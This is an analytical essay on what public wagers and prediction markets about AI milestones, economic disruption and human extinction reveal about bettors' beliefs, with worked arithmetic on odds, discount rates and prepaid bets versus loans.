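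Prices moved toward the right answer late, and 38% of that movement came from orders placed by the person the market was about, compared with 9% from the creators of markets about outside events. Traders who had interacted with the person before did no better than strangers.

Markets on when an AI company will release a model could have the same weakness, because the people who know most about the schedule work at the company and may not be allowed to trade. Adding outsiders wouldn't supply what the insiders know.

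### What changes when a bet moves to a market

Traders on betting markets can often stay anonymous. Polymarket, for example, lets people trade under pseudonyms. An anonymous trader gains little publicity from a bet and avoids taunts after losing, so the bet's side value is probably close to zero. But observers can't use an anonymous trade to learn what a particular skeptic believes.

Markets also let a trader bet against many people instead of one. Nobody has to negotiate odds, so traders have less reason to misstate their credence to get better ones. Because the price moves, the same person can trade at different odds on the same event, which lets an observer put upper and lower bounds on that person's credence. Public AI bets rarely allow this.

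Bracketing is less reliable in a betting market than in a two-person bet, because traders can usually sell before the outcome is known. Someone might buy robot contracts at 20 cents because they expect an impressive demonstration next month to make other traders more optimistic. If they sell at 35 cents after the demonstration, they make 15 cents per contract, even if they never believed the robot would pass the trial.

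Like two-person bets, betting markets tie up money for a long time when the outcome is distant, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders may avoid large orders when the payoff is months away. Mistaken prices may also be slow to correct in a market with few traders. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders.

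Buying contracts as insurance can also distort a market price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, but the housekeeper could also lose clients to the robot. If many housekeepers bought robot contracts to protect their incomes, the price would rise even if nobody had become more confident that the robot would succeed.

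## The record of bets on AI milestones and the economy

Unlike market prices, bets that people make on AI under their own names usually come with reasons, so readers can compare the odds someone accepted with what that person says about the event.

The record includes two more bets besides those Barnett and Besiroglu made in 2022 and the one Grilo made with Manheim. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to bet on AI's performance on ten intellectual tasks. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander, a well-known blogger, to bet on whether the US economy would stay roughly normal. The table gives the probability of the AI outcome at which both sides break even.

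| Bet | Date | The forecaster wins if | Forecaster's stake / skeptic's stake | Break-even probability | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, shorter version | April 2022 | AI reaches at least two of seven milestones by January 1, 2026 | $500 / $500 | 50% | Skeptics conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, longer version | April 2022 | The same, by January 1, 2030 | $1,500 / $500 | 75% | Lost if the shorter version is lost |
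| Marcus and Brundage | December 2024 | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 / $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Grilo and Manheim | May 2025 | US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027 | $1,000 / $2,000 | 33% | Open |
| deBoer's offer to Alexander | February 2026 | At least one of 17 economic conditions fails by February 2029 | $5,000 / $5,000 | 50% | Alexander asked for a later date |

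Only the 2022 bet has a winner so far, and the forecaster won it. Because forecasters can win before a bet's deadline, this result is weak evidence about who is usually right.

### The seven milestones of 2022

In April 2022, a forum post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and feared it would lead to hasty decisions, so they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the version ending in 2026 at even odds, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the version ending in 2030, risking $1,500 to win $500.

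The skeptics needed at least six of the seven milestones to fail. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, the skeptics would be favorites in the shorter version only if each milestone had less than about a 23% chance of being met. In the longer version they needed only a 25% chance of winning, so each milestone could have up to a 34% chance.

The odds on the two bets also imply nearly the same belief. Suppose the skeptics had an even chance of surviving to 2026, and the monthly chance of losing stayed constant after that. They would then have a 24% chance of surviving to 2030, almost exactly what the longer version required. A commenter made the same point without the arithmetic. An observer therefore learned little more from both bets than from one.

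When Barnett announced the bets, he said he expected to lose the longer one. He thought the milestones would probably arrive by 2030, even though he had bet that they would not. He accepted the bet because he thought the odds made it profitable on average, so he must have thought his chance of winning was between 25% and 50%.

In June 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored above 50% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The bet required 90%. Barnett then put his chances of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are the break-even probabilities, so his expected profit on both bets had fallen to zero.

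Barnett blamed his choice of benchmark more than the pace of AI. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and when he finally read the problems he found many of them simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had tried the same training on a larger model. In a later review he found similar mistakes in almost every milestone:

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight |
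|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A training run costing $1 billion or using more than 10³⁰ operations | Computing power was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would lose the bet |
| Above 90% on MATH | About 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated intuition |
| Above 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
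| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An expert he had relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Still probably right to bet against it |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page where traders bet on its outcome, Barnett gave two reasons for expecting to lose. AI had advanced faster than he expected, and he had not thought carefully about the milestones. An observer can't tell from the result alone how much each mistake contributed. A commenter proposed a further bet at the same odds, with a new milestone in place of MATH, which would have helped separate the two. Barnett declined because he had been careless once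 and didn't want to research a replacement.

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23, both more than two years before the 2026 deadline. Neither concession proves that AI had reached two milestones by then. Before Barnett conceded, readers were already announcing that he had lost. Some pointed to GPT-4's high overall score on MMLU, although the terms required 80% on every subject. One pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, although the terms concerned the cost of a single training run. Barnett rejected the supercomputer claim and thought the MMLU one unproven, but he said he was considering paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory.

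He therefore conceded both because defending the bet was a hassle and because he believed he would lose it. Besiroglu, who had the same position in the same bet, conceded nine months later, so using concession dates to measure the speed of AI progress would give two different answers.

### Milestones as stand-ins for general AI

People also argued about whether the bet contradicted the claim it was meant to answer. One critic agreed with the original post but would still have refused the bet. The post gave dangerous AI about a 30% chance, while taking the longer version of the bet required believing there was a 75% chance that at least two milestones would arrive. The critic saw no reason why someone who believed the first figure should believe the second.

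Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen milestones that fell well short of general AI, and Barnett replied that anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. How much higher depends on how likely they are to arrive without dangerous AI. Let x be the chance that at least two milestones arrive by 2030 if AI has *not* become dangerous by then, and assume they are certain to arrive if it has. The total chance is

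0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × x

which reaches 75% only if x is at least 64%. Someone who thought x was 40% would give the milestones a 58% chance. That person could believe the original post completely and should still refuse the bet.

Commenters also disputed Barnett's assumption that general AI would bring the milestones with it. Three of the milestones depended on money or machinery as well as intelligence. The original poster, who later retracted the post, could imagine an AI that was superb at writing software but understood the physical world poorly. Such an AI might become dangerous before anyone had built a reliable self-driving car. Another commenter noted that an AI could gain power through computers without being able to wash a dish.

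Someone who thinks the post's 30% is too high for dangerous AI should be willing to risk $700 to win $300 by betting that it won't arrive. Barnett and Besiroglu instead asked their opponents to risk three times as much as they risked themselves, on milestones that were easier to reach. Their offer was evidence that they thought the milestones less than 75% likely by 2030, which the post had not disputed.

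The same gap limits what their defeat proves, because the bet measured something closer to exam performance than to AI's effect on human life. After Barnett conceded, a commenter argued that he should now accept the original post's forecast of danger between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, saying it depended on the definition of general AI. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He put the second date later because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the effects of impressive software.

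Benchmarks appeal to bettors because both sides can agree in advance on what counts as a score of 80%. But bettors may guess a benchmark's difficulty from its description, a mistake Barnett made with MATH. More ambitious tasks are closer to general AI but harder to judge.

### Ten tasks at ten to one

Marcus and Brundage accepted that trade-off. They agreed that an AI capable of eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that general AI had arrived, and they gave a panel of judges broad discretion to decide the outcome. The judges may take months to decide. They may also count a task that nobody has attempted, if AI could do it by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

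Some of the tasks resemble what an ordinary adult can do: follow a new film or novel, write a short biography without inventing facts, and learn a new video game within hours. Others are professional work, such as drafting a legal brief without false citations or writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Another is turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, each with little or no human help. The two men excluded robotics, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to it.

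Even if AI does the other seven tasks, Brundage needs it to do at least one of those last three. If the other seven were certain and the three hardest were independent and equally likely, each of the three would need a 55% chance for him to break even. They are probably not independent, since a model that can write a great book may well be able to write a great screenplay, so each would need a chance higher than 55%. One reader thought these tasks required more than general AI and told Marcus he had got a good deal.

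The odds are much stronger evidence of Brundage's beliefs than of Marcus's. If both cared only about the money, Brundage gave AI more than a 91% chance of success and Marcus gave it less. Even an enthusiast who gave AI an 80% chance could have taken Marcus's side, since he needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even. According to the bet's text, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

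Other forecasters gave Brundage much worse chances. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving him a 17% chance. At that probability, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410. Metaculus users were more confident about the easier tasks, giving a 99% chance that AI could answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it could formalize arbitrary proofs.

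Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, but both men promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins. The winner chooses where the whole $22,000 goes. An observer would have to consider this pledge before concluding from the stakes that Brundage disagreed sharply.

The remaining financial incentive depends on how much the two men's choices of charity differ. Suppose each thinks a dollar given to the other's chosen charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. If Brundage loses, his $20,000 does as much good, in his view, as $16,000 given to his own choice, so he loses the equivalent of $4,000. If he wins, he gains the equivalent of $400 because Marcus's money goes to Brundage's choice instead. His break-even probability is still 4,000 / 4,400, or 91%, but the effective stakes are a fifth as large.

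Publicity matters more when the effective stakes are smaller. If the bet brings Brundage attention worth $1,000, he needs an 86% chance of winning to break even without the pledge and a 68% chance with it. If he thought both charities equally good, he would have no financial reason to care who won. The donation may show that he took the exercise seriously, but it isn't evidence of confidence, because he pays it whether he is right or wrong. His reputation is probably the larger stake, since he had already published his views and described the bet as a way to test them.

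### A bet with almost no edge

Manheim, who took the high-unemployment side against Grilo, was unusually open about his reasons. He said that the odds were close to fair by his own estimate and that he was betting mostly to put his pessimistic views on record. If he gave his side a 35% chance of winning, for example, his edge was under two percentage points and his expected profit was $50 on a $1,000 stake.

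Dan Keys, a commenter, objected to bets like this. He thought people had become so keen to show that they bet on their beliefs that they accepted odds with no expected profit. In his view, everyone else benefits mainly from both sides trying to find bets that they expect to be very profitable for their size.

The arithmetic supports Keys. If readers know that both bettors insist on an edge of at least ten points, a bet at a price of 33% implies that the forecaster's credence is at least 43% and the skeptic's is at most 23%, so they disagree by at least 20 points. If both would accept a negligible edge, they may barely disagree. But if everyone followed Keys's advice, two people who disagreed by less than 20 points would never bet, and readers would not see their disagreement.

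Manheim's views are on record mainly through his comments. The bet alone shows only that his credence was at least 1/3, assuming he had no other motive. His remark that the price was about right suggests that his credence wasn't much higher. Kwa thought a price of 25% or lower would have better reflected the midpoint between the two men's views. He pointed out that Grilo was willing to offer the same 2:1 odds for 2029, when AI would have had two more years to affect jobs.

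That later offer is better evidence of Grilo's beliefs than the bet he signed. He offered to bet $10,000 against Kwa's $5,000 that unemployment in 2029 would not exceed 8%. The stakes were five times as large and the deadline was less favorable to him, so he was less likely to be betting for publicity, and his credence for 2027 was probably well below 1/3. Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on unemployment or on how soon powerful AI would arrive.

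Manheim also called the bet a hedge, but the winnings go to an organization or fund of his choice. They protect him only to the extent that they replace donations he would otherwise have made, or that the causes he supports would need money more in a bad economy. If he valued a dollar donated in a bad economy 1.5 times as much, he could accept the bet at any credence above 25%.

The bet is a poor measure of beliefs about AI, because Manheim could win through an ordinary recession and Grilo could win even if AI made startling progress. Manheim thought AI might displace workers if AI companies kept doing well, and the stock market might crash if they did badly. He was also pessimistic about US economic policy. Kwa argued that even general AI might not push unemployment above 8% by 2027, since the economic boom it caused would create other jobs.

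The average of the monthly rates in 2027 determines who wins the bet, and the loser makes the donation in January 2028.

### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

deBoer made his offer because he thought betting was the only way left to get anyone to take skepticism seriously. He complained that writers kept making extraordinary predictions about AI without evidence, and he planned to stop writing about the subject for a while. As quoted in Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, he preferred economic statistics to terms like "general AI" because vague terms let people change their claims later.

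Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the 17 conditions, all of which must be true on February 14, 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and inflation-adjusted output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Other conditions limit changes in productivity, share prices, inflation, white-collar jobs, wages and inequality.

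Many readers found these limits absurdly generous to deBoer. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer explained that he had struggled to find limits that would not make him lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI, like the one that had pushed unemployment to 15% about five years earlier. But with limits this wide, the economy could change enormously and still count as normal. Output could grow by more than 10% a year for three years without breaking the 35% limit.

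Another condition would probably fail first. The bet limits the rise in labor productivity to 20% over the three years, so output could grow by 35% only if people also worked about 12% more hours in total. A reader who judged the bet by its most generous condition would therefore overestimate deBoer's chances.

DeBoer is most likely to lose on the jobs condition, which requires that no occupational category tracked by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lose half its jobs. It would take an extraordinary upheaval for a broad category such as healthcare support to lose that many, but if "category" means a narrow occupation, deBoer could lose the whole bet because AI replaced interpreters and translators. Kling thought this condition rash, and zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sided with deBoer on all the others.

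Manifold traders bet on the conditions separately as well as together. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, the jobs condition stood at 71%, and according to a comment there, the individual conditions mostly traded around 90%. If they were independent, with 16 at 90% and one at 71%, the chance of all 17 holding would be only 13%. The combined market put deBoer's chance of winning at 61%. To be consistent with the jobs market, that figure could be no higher than 71%, because he can't win unless the jobs condition holds. Traders apparently expected either a normal economy or one in which many conditions failed at once, so the 17 conditions are far from being 17 separate tests of deBoer's opinion.

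Alexander did not accept the three-year deadline. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes him as saying that his median date for general AI was in the early 2030s, that its economic effects might take a few more years, and that he was willing to make the same bet for 2036. *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), TBPN's summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that he saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two had not agreed on terms at that point.

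Alexander's published probabilities suggest a simpler explanation for his refusal. In *My AI Opinions*, posted in June 2026, he defined general AI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. A straight line between those figures gives roughly a 30% chance by the deadline of deBoer's bet. The chance of economic disruption by then would be lower still, because any effects would take time to appear. Alexander needed a 50% chance to break even, so he had good reason to refuse unless he saw a large risk of disruption from other causes.

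With a 2036 deadline and a three-year delay, general AI would have to arrive by about 2033, which has a chance of about 46% on the same line. Recessions and shrinking occupations could add the few percentage points he needed. His counteroffer was therefore close to fair by his own numbers, like Manheim's bet. It doesn't suggest that he was abandoning a prediction of disruption by 2029, because his probabilities did not amount to such a prediction.

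deBoer could have kept his deadline and changed the odds instead. If he had risked $15,000 against Alexander's $5,000, Alexander would have needed only a 25% chance to break even. A skeptic who gave disruption a 5% chance would still have expected to make $4,000. An offer like that would have tested whether the two men disagreed about the next three years, which the even-money offer could not do.

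The claim that most annoyed deBoer also came from someone other than Alexander. According to TBPN, deBoer was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and thought Amodei was predicting that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Alexander's refusal can't show whether Amodei believes his own predictions.

### Skeptics about the date

Someone can take the skeptic's side of a short bet without being a skeptic about AI. Setting aside his worry about the jobs condition, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, so at even odds he should have preferred deBoer's side. Yet he was not at all persuaded by deBoer's skepticism and expected many or all of the limits to break within six or eight years. If Kling had bet on deBoer, an observer would have learned what he expected through 2029 but could easily have misread his view of the 2030s.

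deBoer's own skepticism reaches much further than his three-year deadline. He told TBPN's interviewers that AI would matter and eliminate some jobs but would not fundamentally remake human life. Winning in 2029 would be only weak evidence for that. Accepting Alexander's version for 2036 would have exposed more of what he believes.

Caplan accepted a later deadline than deBoer, 2044, in his bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was undecided about whether the change would be very good or very bad, so they designed a bet that covers both outcomes. This let Karnofsky bet on the size of the change without predicting its direction. deBoer's limits on output work the same way, since he loses if output rises or falls far enough.

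It also makes Karnofsky's credence harder to infer, because $5,000 would matter less to him after an AI boom and could matter much more after a collapse. An observer would need to know how likely he thinks each outcome is to know whether to adjust the estimate of his credence up or down.

Caplan has taken the skeptic's side here and in both of his extinction wagers, but he takes AI seriously. He compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. The bet's 2044 deadline allows decades for AI to have its effect too, so he could be right about the comparison and still lose.

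## Bets on human extinction, where the winner cannot collect

Karnofsky can collect $5,000 from Caplan if AI transforms the economy, but someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't be paid for being right, because both bettors will be dead. A forecaster has nothing to win from an ordinary bet on extinction, so refusing one doesn't show what they believe.

### Paying the forecaster first

A *prepaid bet* gets around this by having the skeptic pay first. The skeptic gives the forecaster, say, $100 to spend right away. If people are still alive on an agreed date, the forecaster pays back a larger sum, such as $200. If everyone is dead by then, the forecaster has had the use of the $100 without having to repay anything.

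In a post on Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", because the seller collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. In one of his examples, a forecaster who expects US government bonds to be worthless in 12 years takes $1 now from someone who disagrees. Jones thought a promise to repay $2 would be plenty if the forecaster could offer security, and suggested perhaps $4 otherwise. Those repayments amount to returns of about 6% and 12% a year. A lender who wants the same average return from both is allowing for a 50% chance that the forecaster without security never pays.

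A prepaid bet involves the same payments as a loan. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of $100 now for $200 in ten years, which is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. In general, a promise to repay double after T years implies an annual interest rate of

2^(1/T) − 1

If the repayment also rises with inflation, this is a *real* rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

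### Three prepaid bets on AI

Caplan and Grilo have each taken the skeptic's side of such a bet, and Colbourn has taken the forecaster's side twice:

| Skeptic and forecaster | Skeptic pays | Forecaster repays, plus inflation | Implied real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in January 2017 | $200 if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 if Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027 | 21% |
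| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030 | At least 19% |

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the 2017 bet, and he wins only if an AI outside human control ends the world. If something else killed everyone, he would owe the money, but nobody could collect it. For that reason, Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

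Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. He had lost both of his large bets in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, so he had Caplan bet that the world would survive, hoping both men's records would hold. He added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that he wanted to increase his donations by betting with someone very worried about AI. He had come to think that money did more good in animal welfare than in preventing extinction. He paid the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. If Colbourn loses, Grilo plans to send the repayment to The Humane League, an animal charity.

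Grilo's terms mention heirs, which removes an ambiguity. A reader commented under Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* that someone who borrows until 2040 without expecting to repay may be betting on extinction or only on their own death. Yudkowsky's debt also passes to his main heir, if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

### What each side needs to believe

Let q be Colbourn's credence that everyone will be dead by the end of 2027, and let d be his real *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which money loses value to him because it arrives later. At a discount rate of 5%, €105 in a year's time is worth €100 now. Grilo counts 3.67 years from the bet to the repayment. If Colbourn values a euro for PauseAI as much as a euro of his own, he profits on average when

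10,000 ≥ (1 − q) × 20,000 / (1 + d)^3.67

which rearranges to

q ≥ 1 − (1 + d)^3.67 / 2

The same formula applies to the other two bets with a different number of years. The table uses 13 years for Yudkowsky's bet and four, rounded up slightly, for Caplan's bet with Colbourn.

| Forecaster | Extinction risk needed at d = 0% | At d = 5% | At d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 50% | 6% | None |
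| Colbourn, with Grilo | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Colbourn, with Caplan | 50% | 39% | 27% |

At an ordinary discount rate, the bet was worth taking if Yudkowsky gave extinction about a 6% chance, well below the 50% that repaying double might suggest. At a 10% discount rate, he should have accepted even if he was sure the world would survive. Caplan also thought of it mainly as a bet on interest rates, since he could double his money without Yudkowsky only if real rates reached 5.5%.

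Colbourn's bets are more informative because the money comes due much sooner. Before the bet with Grilo, he had said that general AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. If general AI was equally likely to arrive in any month of those five years and doom followed at once, the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 would be about 64%. In the comments on Grilo's post, however, Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. Grilo understood Colbourn's median date for extinction to be slightly after January 2028. With that median, Colbourn would expect to lose a little money at a discount rate of zero, but would have an edge of nearly ten percentage points at a rate of 5%.

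Grilo compared the bet with a global stock fund that he expected to grow by 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, €10,000 would become about €12,000 over 3.67 years. The bet returns €20,000 if Colbourn pays in full, so a 60% chance of full repayment would be enough to match the fund. Grilo expected to receive 90% of the money on average, or €18,000.

Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at 1 in 10 million a year, or about 1 in 2.7 million over the length of the bet. That is too small to affect his decision, which depends much more on the chance that Colbourn doesn't pay. Even with the 10% chance of nonpayment he allows for, Grilo would have expected to profit from the same terms at any extinction risk up to about one in three. His acceptance therefore shows only that he puts the risk below about one in three, and an observer has to take his word that his estimate is about 900,000 times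 lower than that.

A bet can also test a more specific belief, such as that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would destroy the world. A commenter under Caplan's 2017 post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000 plus inflation if someone created such an AI and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky profits on average only if the chance of both happening is less than 1%. If he thought such an AI was 50% likely, he would have to give the world less than a 1 in 50 chance of surviving it to expect a profit. But the stake was only $10, and because the bet had no deadline, discounting the future payment could raise these limits considerably.

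### Why not take out a loan?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, argued that the bet was a bad one for Colbourn, given his own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. As with the bet, he would owe nothing if everyone died before the loan came due, so borrowing would have given him the same protection for less money.

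Suppose the loan has a real interest rate of r and Colbourn repays it all at once after T years. Let V be the value to him today of a euro he would have at that time if people survive. His expected profits are

Bet: 10,000 − (1 − q) × V × 20,000

Loan: 10,000 − (1 − q) × V × 10,000 × (1 + r)^T

Subtracting the loan from the bet leaves

(1 − q) × V × 10,000 × ((1 + r)^T − 2)

Unless extinction is certain, everything before the last bracket is positive. The bet is therefore better than the loan only if (1 + r)^T is above 2, whatever Colbourn believes about extinction. Over 3.67 years, this means a real interest rate above 21%. If the loan is cheaper than that, a person should take it whether they give extinction a 1% or a 99% chance.

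The objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky's bet. With inflation at 2%, a 13-year loan would have been better for him than the bet only at an interest rate below about 7.6% a year, and few banks would make an unsecured loan on those terms.

The case for a loan over Colbourn's bet is also weaker if the loan requires monthly payments, as personal loans usually do. On a four-year loan of €10,000 at 10%, the payments are about €254 a month. If everyone died after three years, Colbourn would already have repaid €9,100 on the loan but nothing on the bet. If people survived, the loan would cost €12,200 in total and the bet €20,000. Ignoring inflation and discounting, he should prefer the bet if he thinks the chance of extinction after three years is more than 46%. The probability of extinction cancels out completely only for a *balloon loan*, on which the borrower pays nothing until the end.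 iter.ca notes that most balloon loans are mortgages on land, because a lender who has received no payments could lose everything.

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He answered that two prominent people were going on record with predictions, and he thought the bet would be just a loan without the public debate.

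Robin Hanson had raised a related difficulty when Yudkowsky proposed a scheme for betting on the apocalypse. As Fox summarizes it, the interest rate on a long-term loan depends on many things that are hard to separate. People may accept a high rate because they expect extinction, but also because they are impatient or short of money. In *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's post, Yudkowsky called Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown" and said he should have conceded sooner. He made his bet with Caplan less than five years later.

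As iter.ca points out, someone who expects AI to make everyone so rich that money stops mattering should also be happy to borrow now and repay later. Colbourn's terms would suit a person who saw no chance of extinction but a 50% chance of that much wealth by 2028.

### Colbourn's reasons for betting

Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan. He had tried to mortgage a property he owned, but lenders cared only about his income, a small and irregular amount of rent. He could borrow at about 10% a year through Aave, an online lending system that takes cryptocurrency as security, but he worried that the rate might rise above 15% and that he could lose the cryptocurrency he had put up.

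Even at 15% interest, Colbourn would have owed about €16,700 after 3.67 years, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet, so the price alone doesn't justify it. But Grilo asked for no security, and an unsecured loan to someone without a steady income would normally cost more than one backed by cryptocurrency. Stein-Perlman also suggested that Colbourn sell his investments and reinvest half the proceeds at twice the exposure, using borrowed money, which would free the other half. Colbourn answered that a 50% fall in the market could then wipe him out.

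His main reason was publicity. He wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and he wanted people who dismissed it to risk their own money too. A loan at 10% would have cost him about €14,200, so the bet costs him €5,800 more if people survive. He put the chance of survival at 50%, which makes the expected extra cost €2,900. The bet was worth making if the attention (the *side value* in an earlier calculation) was worth more than that to him.

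Colbourn thought a larger bet would attract more attention. Caplan and Yudkowsky already had a small one, so he believed his own had to involve a significant amount, and he offered to go as high as $250,000. A larger stake usually makes publicity a less likely motive, but given his reasoning, the €10,000 doesn't prove that he was betting on his beliefs.

Colbourn had also hoped to bet against an "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He thought that betting against a fellow member of the effective altruism movement instead sent a weaker signal, because such people mostly agree that AI is dangerous. One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a money-losing bet as a statement of belief when the real return was publicity, though they praised Colbourn for being open about it. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

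He may also mind the repayment less because he approves of Grilo's cause. If he valued each euro that went to an animal charity at 30 cents, repaying €20,000 would feel like losing €14,000, about the same as the crypto loan.

### When money now is worth more than money later

The calculations so far assume that PauseAI can do as much good with a euro in 2028 as in 2024. Colbourn disagrees. Let k be the value of a euro to his cause in 2024, divided by its value in 2028 if people are still alive. Leaving out the discount rate, he should accept when

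k × 10,000 ≥ (1 − q) × 20,000

or

q ≥ 1 − k / 2

For the bet to be worth taking, Colbourn must put the chance of extinction at 50% or more if k is 1, and at 25% or more if k is 1.5. If k is 2, he should accept even if he is certain that everyone will survive. Someone who gave extinction by 2027 a negligible chance could reasonably take Colbourn's side if they thought laws passed in the next two years would decide how dangerous AI became later in the century.

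Colbourn said that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more, in expectation, than $19,000 at the end of 2027. This seems to imply that k is above 1.9, so he needed less than a 5% chance of extinction to justify the bet. But he may already have allowed for the chance that nobody would be alive to use the later money. If the chance of extinction is 50%, $19,000 in 2027 is worth only as much as $9,500 that people are sure to be able to use, and his remark would show only that k is above 0.95.

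The value of early donations explains why he wanted to raise €10,000 in 2024, but not why he raised it through a bet. Money from a cheap loan would have reached PauseAI just as soon. The bet was the better choice only if he valued the publicity or couldn't get a suitable loan.

### Money kept for repayment

A forecaster who intends to repay has to set aside money to do so. If Colbourn earned 5% a year after inflation, he would need to set aside about €16,700 in 2024 to have €20,000 in 2028. Yudkowsky argued to Colbourn online that this defeats the purpose of the bet. A commenter on Grilo's post agreed, saying that Colbourn would do better to donate the money himself than to permanently set aside twice as much to get someone else to donate it.

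The table compares these choices for someone who starts with €16,700:

| | Accept the bet and set aside the repayment | Donate €10,000 without a bet |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI receives in 2024 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Free to spend before 2028 | €0 | €6,700 |
| Left after repayment in 2028 if people survive and nothing was spent | €0 | €8,000 |

Donating directly leaves this person better off whether or not everyone dies, so the probability of extinction again makes no difference.

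Colbourn answered that he gave people about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway and would still have it if he was wrong about extinction. This explains how he could afford to repay, but he could still have sold €10,000 of those savings and donated the proceeds.

His stronger answer was that he expected his investments, mainly start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double in value by 2028 if people survived. If he was right, selling €10,000 of them to pay for the donation would cost him more than €20,000 by then, and the bet was cheaper. This argument depends on his skill as an investor rather than his views about extinction, and the investments could also lose money and leave him unable to repay.

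Some assets are useful even while they serve as security. The commenter gwern pointed out under Jones's Econlib post that someone who expects the apocalypse still needs somewhere to live until then. With a mortgage, they can keep the house and spend the borrowed money. A mortgage makes less sense for a house the owner rents out, as Colbourn does, because selling it would raise more money to spend before the end.

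A forecaster can also repay from future wages, as readers suggested in *Betting on bad futures*. This removes the problem for small bets. Colbourn hardly needs to lock up savings for years to pay Caplan $500 in 2030.

If the forecaster doesn't set money aside, the skeptic has to worry about getting paid, because someone who is sure the world will end has every reason to spend their money first. One reader in the same discussion said that believing in doom next year was evidence that a person shouldn't be trusted with a loan. A commenter under Caplan's 2017 post thought Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower would depend on how devoted he remained to his beliefs about AI. Skeptics therefore take the greatest risk with the most certain forecasters, and may prefer to bet with people who have doubts.

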